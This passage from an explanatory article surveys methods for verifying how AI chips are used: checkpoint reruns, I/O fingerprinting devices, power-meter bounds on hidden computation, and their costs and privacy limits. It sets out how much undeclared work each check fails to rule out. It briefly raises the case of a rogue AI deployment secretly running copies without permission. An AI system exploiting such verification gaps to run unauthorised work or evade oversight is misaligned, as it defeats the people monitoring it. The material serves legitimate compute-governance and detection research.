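For example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirms jobs that explain 95% of them, the remaining 10.8 million could run 5,000 chips for the whole period. At a site with 300,000 chips, the same 5% could run 15,000. The method needs a good record of each site but no estimate of the world's stock of chips, so growth in AI use weakens it only as individual operators get bigger.

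The verifier needs to repeat only some of the work. A training run produces checkpoints, saved copies of the partly trained model. The verifier can pick a few pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random, rerun the training from the first to the second, and check whether the result matches the second. For inference, it can rerun a sample of requests.

It is harder to work out how many chip-hours a confirmed job should have taken. One of the formulas that Baker and colleagues give is

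chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. Suppose a job takes a million chip-hours at 50% utilization, and so would take 1.25 million at 40%. If the operator achieves 50% but the verifier assumes 40%, the operator gets credit for 250,000 chip-hours that it could have spent on something else. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator manages only 40%, a fifth of its time looks unexplained. Baker and colleagues would assume a high but achievable figure and help honest operators reach it.

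The verifier could instead count the operations that the chips performed, but chips often perform the same operation more than once. During training, a chip calculates many intermediate results that it needs again later. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the chip discard some and recalculate them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that requires 10^25 operations but for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25, or 50% more.

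A verifier who ignores the repeats would suspect an honest operator of hiding half a unit of work, but one who allows for them can't easily tell whether the extra half unit was repetition or a secret job. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the number of operations performed for each one required. The strictest cap would ban repeats, but this would make training substantially less efficient. Inference has no such repeats by default, so an operator that mostly serves customers should be easier to check than one that mostly trains models.

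Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler check that avoids this problem. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links between groups. Training a large model across many groups would be too slow. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras, without reading any code. But the slow links would still allow text inference, so the check wouldn't catch a company or a rogue deployment secretly running thousands of copies of a finished model. Better methods for training across distant sites could also weaken the check.

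### Recording what goes in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to support this kind of accounting. It would sit on every data link between a cluster and the outside world and compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility. The facility would check that the data match the hashes and that the declared work explains the data.

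If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't rise with traffic, so the test can stay just as sensitive to a given percentage of false records when legitimate use triples. But an operator that tripled its traffic could still hide three times as much computing at the same percentage.

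The design would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the cluster, but it would not stop the work itself. It also depends on guards or cameras to ensure that no unmonitored cable leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues have so far published a specification, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months with comparatively cheap parts.

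### What a power meter can rule out

An external power meter is attractive because an operator can't falsify its readings by changing the software on its chips. Every operation uses energy, so more hidden work means a higher reading. But the energy per operation varies widely, for reasons the meter doesn't measure.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter would fail to rule out. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the verifier has already confirmed the declared work. In slightly simplified notation, their bound is

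β = the smaller of h × (r₁ − r₂) ÷ r₃ + b and (1 − h) × γ

The symbols mean the following.

- β is the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't exclude. A value of 1 is as much as the machine could do in the whole period at its peak speed for the declared type of arithmetic.
- h is the share of that capacity that the declared work uses.
- r₁ and r₂ are the highest and lowest average energy that a declared operation might use.
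- r₃ is the lowest average energy that a hidden operation might use.
- b is the extra room that comes from not knowing exactly how much energy goes to overhead, such as idle power and cooling. It equals the uncertainty in that energy, divided by r₃ and by the machine's capacity.
- γ is the chip's peak speed on the hidden work divided by its peak speed on the declared work. It can exceed 1 because chips handle less precise numbers faster.

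The first expression gives the limit set by energy. On an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, a declared operation might use from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one as little as 0.51. So for each declared operation, the verifier has to allow for up to 1.09 picojoules that might have gone elsewhere, enough for about two hidden operations. Doubling the declared work doubles this allowance, so more legitimate work can hide more undeclared work.

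The second expression gives the limit set by time, because a chip busy with declared work has less time for anything else. The table applies both limits to the A100, using Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, for which b is about 0.26 and γ is 2.

| Declared work (h) | Limit from energy | Limit from time | Hidden work not ruled out (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
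| 70% | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

The bound on hidden work is highest when declared work uses 42% of capacity. The meter then can't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the entire period at its declared type of arithmetic. Use near this level is not unusual. Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly reach about half of a chip's peak speed, and at 50% the bound is still 1.0.

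The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that everything uncertain favors the cheater at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity, in a case where the formula gives a limit of 0.72. So the most a cheater could hide from the meter on this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity. At a big data center, even the lower figure would amount to a large secret project.

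Further checks and assumptions reduce the bound a lot. If the verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy the work uses, the bound falls to 0.34. If the hidden work also has to use at least as much energy per operation as the realistic AI workloads that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the bound falls to 0.071. Narrowing the range for overhead as well brings it to 0.059.

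No verifier could get the bound down to 0.059 today. Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, because energy per operation changes with clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues say that nobody has a deployable way to observe clock speed, and without it the bound stays near 1. The minimum energy for hidden work also depends on an assumption about what a cheater would want to run, which the verifier can't confirm with a power meter.

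The measurements are also limited to a few A100s, mostly tested one at a time, and to an energy counter inside the chip. An external meter would also pick up cooling and power-conversion losses, which would widen the bound. Kimpson and colleagues offer no bound for a whole facility. If the 0.059 figure applied to a site with 100,000 chips, the work of 5,900 chips could go unexplained, or 17,700 if the site tripled in size.

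### Cost, privacy and consent

The cheapest improvement would probably be for a few companies to disclose numbers they already have. Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold, and the hyperscalers, which own 71% of the world's AI computing, know how many they have. If all of them gave exact figures for the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 5.8 million would be left to trace. If outsiders could estimate the legitimate holdings among those to within 15%, the detection limit would fall from 6 million to about 1.7 million without any new devices. This would help only with missing chips, and somebody would have to check the figures, since a company could be mistaken or lying.

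Checking what chips do costs more. Baker and colleagues think that precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors or network taps, one for every AI chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Security features inside the chips, which some chips already have, could give the most detailed records. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers to break the current versions. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

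Privacy is a bigger obstacle for records of use than for registers. A register contains owners and addresses, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Records detailed enough to rerun a job include the model, its data and its code, which a developer has strong reasons to keep secret. The usual proposal is to check these records in a cluster that both sides guard and that releases only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an open challenge. Storage is a smaller problem. They estimate that storing customers' requests so that they can be checked would add around 0.01% to the cost of processing them.

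Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors who can read the code on a cluster don't need new hardware to tell what it is doing. Few companies would voluntarily allow such access, and a government running a secret project would refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear agreements do, but this works only on parties that have signed one.

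Getting the operator's consent is much less of a problem when an AI system is running without permission, because the operator is a victim and has its own reasons to look. The operator can also read its own code and set its own clock speeds, so it doesn't have to infer everything from a power meter.
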